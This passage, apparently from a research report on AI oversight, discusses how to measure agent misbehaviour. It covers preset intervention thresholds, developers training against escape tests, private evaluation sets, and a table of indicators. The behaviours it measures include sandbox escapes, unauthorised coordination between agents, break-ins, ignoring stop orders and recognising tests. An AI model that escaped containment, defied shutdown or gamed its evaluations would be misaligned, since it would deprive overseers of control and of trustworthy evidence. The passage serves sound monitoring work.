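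Staff who have just dealt with several false alarms may find it hard to follow that policy, which is one reason to set the threshold beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to finish a run. OpenAI is developing severity-based triggers for attempts to cross a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents, and it also plans thresholds for intervening during training. A useful threshold would specify the measure and its denominator, the level that triggers action, the action, and who has the authority to take it.

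Setting the thresholds in advance also prevents people from changing the standard once they know the result, as does defining a hardened target in advance. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders check whether the company kept to them.

With many indicators, some will cross their thresholds by chance. If eight independent indicators each give a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in about 34% of months. Analysts could therefore require two indicators based on different evidence to agree before making a claim about causes. One severe signal should be enough to stop a dangerous run, because waiting for a second could use up most of the warning time.

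### When developers train against the measure

An indicator becomes less informative once developers try to improve their scores on it. If a developer trains its models on a published test of sandbox escapes, the escape rate may fall because the models have become more careful or because they have learned to recognise the test. The likelihood ratio of a low escape rate then moves towards 1, which means that a low rate is weaker evidence that the models are careful.

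Small tests are the easiest to target. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 were improving. A developer that trained on similar tasks could have raised its model's time horizon considerably without making the model better at much else, though this doesn't mean that any developer did.

Developers can improve a measure without gaming it. When Anthropic removed training environments that rewarded cheating, it was addressing a likely cause of escape attempts and meant to lower their rate. Training on the escape test itself would be gaming the measure. Outsiders can't tell from a published score which of the two happened, so developers should disclose whether they used the test, or anything made from it, in training.

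A better safeguard is to have an independent evaluator keep a second set of tasks that the developer never sees. Suppose escape attempts fall from 10% to 1% on the public tasks but only from 10% to 8% on the private ones. Most of the improvement would then be limited to the public tasks. The evaluator would have to replace the private tasks regularly, since developers can learn about them from the results or from running them on their own computers.

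Measures taken from ordinary use are harder to game than tests, but their results are easier to hide. A developer can lower its count of incidents by looking for them less carefully, so the count should be reported with the amount of monitoring.

### What each indicator can show

In the table, a dash means that the indicator provides little direct evidence about that cause.

| Indicator | Favours capability | Favours propensity | Favours configuration | Main confounder | Data to publish |
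|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per run | A larger share of attempts succeed | Agents take a larger share of openings | Agents meet more openings per run | Better detection; a changing mix of uses | Runs, openings, attempts and successes, by month and model |
| Misbehaviour after a correction | Agents find a new, harder route | Agents continue although they know it is out of bounds | It stops | How far the agent had got when the correction came | Rates before and after each single change |
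| Misbehaviour across models in one setup | It rises with skill when training is alike | It differs between equally skilled models | It is similar in all models and falls when the setup changes | Models recognising a test | Results by stage of attack; share of runs that suspect a test |
| Success on hardened and misconfigured targets | Success on hardened targets rises | – | Agents get into misconfigured targets only | Larger budgets; no active defenders | Both success rates, budgets and the written standard |
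| Novelty of the weaknesses used | Break-ins need new flaws | – | Open paths and exposed passwords are enough | Easy targets hiding skill; more searching | Hardest necessary step; new flaws found per GPU hour |
| Out-of-bounds attempts per blocked hour | – | The rate rises on the same tasks | Attempts are concentrated in broken tasks | A rate that changes during long runs | Attempts, blocked hours and which tasks are broken |
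| Failure to stop when ordered | – | Agents ignore requests they have verified | Failures disappear once agents can verify requests | Reasonable suspicion of fake requests | Responses to genuine and fake requests |
| Time horizon | Misbehaviour rises with the horizon when training and setup are fixed | Misbehaviour changes with training at the same horizon | Misbehaviour changes with the setup at the same horizon | Few long tasks; estimated human times | Results for each task, including illegitimate successes |
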